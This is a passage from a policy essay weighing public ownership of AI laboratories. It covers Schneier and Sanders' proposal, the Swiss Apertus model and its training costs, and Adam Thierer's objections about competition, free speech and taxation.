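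Schneier and Sanders favor more modest aims. They would replace the companies' competing training runs with fewer, chosen for public benefit, which would save money and energy. However, if other companies and countries kept racing, the public laboratories would soon fall behind, especially if researchers left for better pay. Schneier and Sanders accept that some employees would leave, but doubt that private companies could keep paying such high salaries. Their doubt is plausible if the whole industry collapses, but much less so if Google and the Chinese developers survive.

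Ending the companies' pursuit of AGI could reduce the danger from their research. Public ownership would not by itself make the laboratories safe, because officials might want quick results as much as investors do. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open. Openness would help outsiders find flaws and political bias, but if it included publishing a model's weights, the laboratory could not withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. Congress would have to decide whether a public laboratory could keep a model secret, and who outside the laboratory could review that decision.

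### What Switzerland built

Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing center in Switzerland released the Apertus model in September 2025. It is a useful test of what public funding can produce. The developers trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the code and the methods for preparing the data. They excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if it had been gathered before the request.

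Training Apertus took an estimated 6 × 10^24 operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a third of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The developers estimated that the main training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost $22 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the supercomputer's construction. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $17.6 billion, or $8 million an hour, although much of that went on serving customers.

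In the developers' own tests of general language understanding, Apertus scored about the same as Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had released 14 months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, and well behind the best commercial models of its time.

Apertus shows that public institutions can build a competent model cheaply and let anyone examine how they did it. It is useful for research and for languages that companies neglect. But its developers did not have the budget of a frontier company, so its performance can't show whether a public laboratory with that much money would keep up with those companies.

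### The R Street Institute's objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes government ownership of AI developers, from complete nationalization to small shareholdings. In his view, markets reveal which ideas work because many firms try them and some fail. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He also thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech.

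The objection about competition applies most strongly to a monopoly, whether public or private, and AT&T's suppression of the answering machine supports this objection. It applies less to a public laboratory that works alongside private companies, because the laboratory adds another group trying its own ideas. A small, nonvoting stake would also leave managers free to choose their research. Thierer could reply that officials will not stay passive once the government owns shares, and the pressure on Intel makes that a serious concern.

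His warning about speech is harder to answer. People increasingly use AI to find information and to write, and a government that owned the main systems could influence both. Private owners can also bias a model, but their customers can leave for a competitor. Leaving would be difficult if the government controlled every leading developer. A public laboratory could publish its instructions to the model and have a board that the president could not dismiss. These protections would work best if people could still choose a private model.

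Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Taxes are a good alternative if the aim is to share the money, because they don't give officials votes in the companies or a reason to favor one of them. Amodei has also suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to support people who lose their jobs. But a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that is worth a trillion dollars and has not yet made a profit, whereas the public would own part of that value if it held shares. Broad taxes also would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model, so Congress would still have to decide whether general regulation should include that power.
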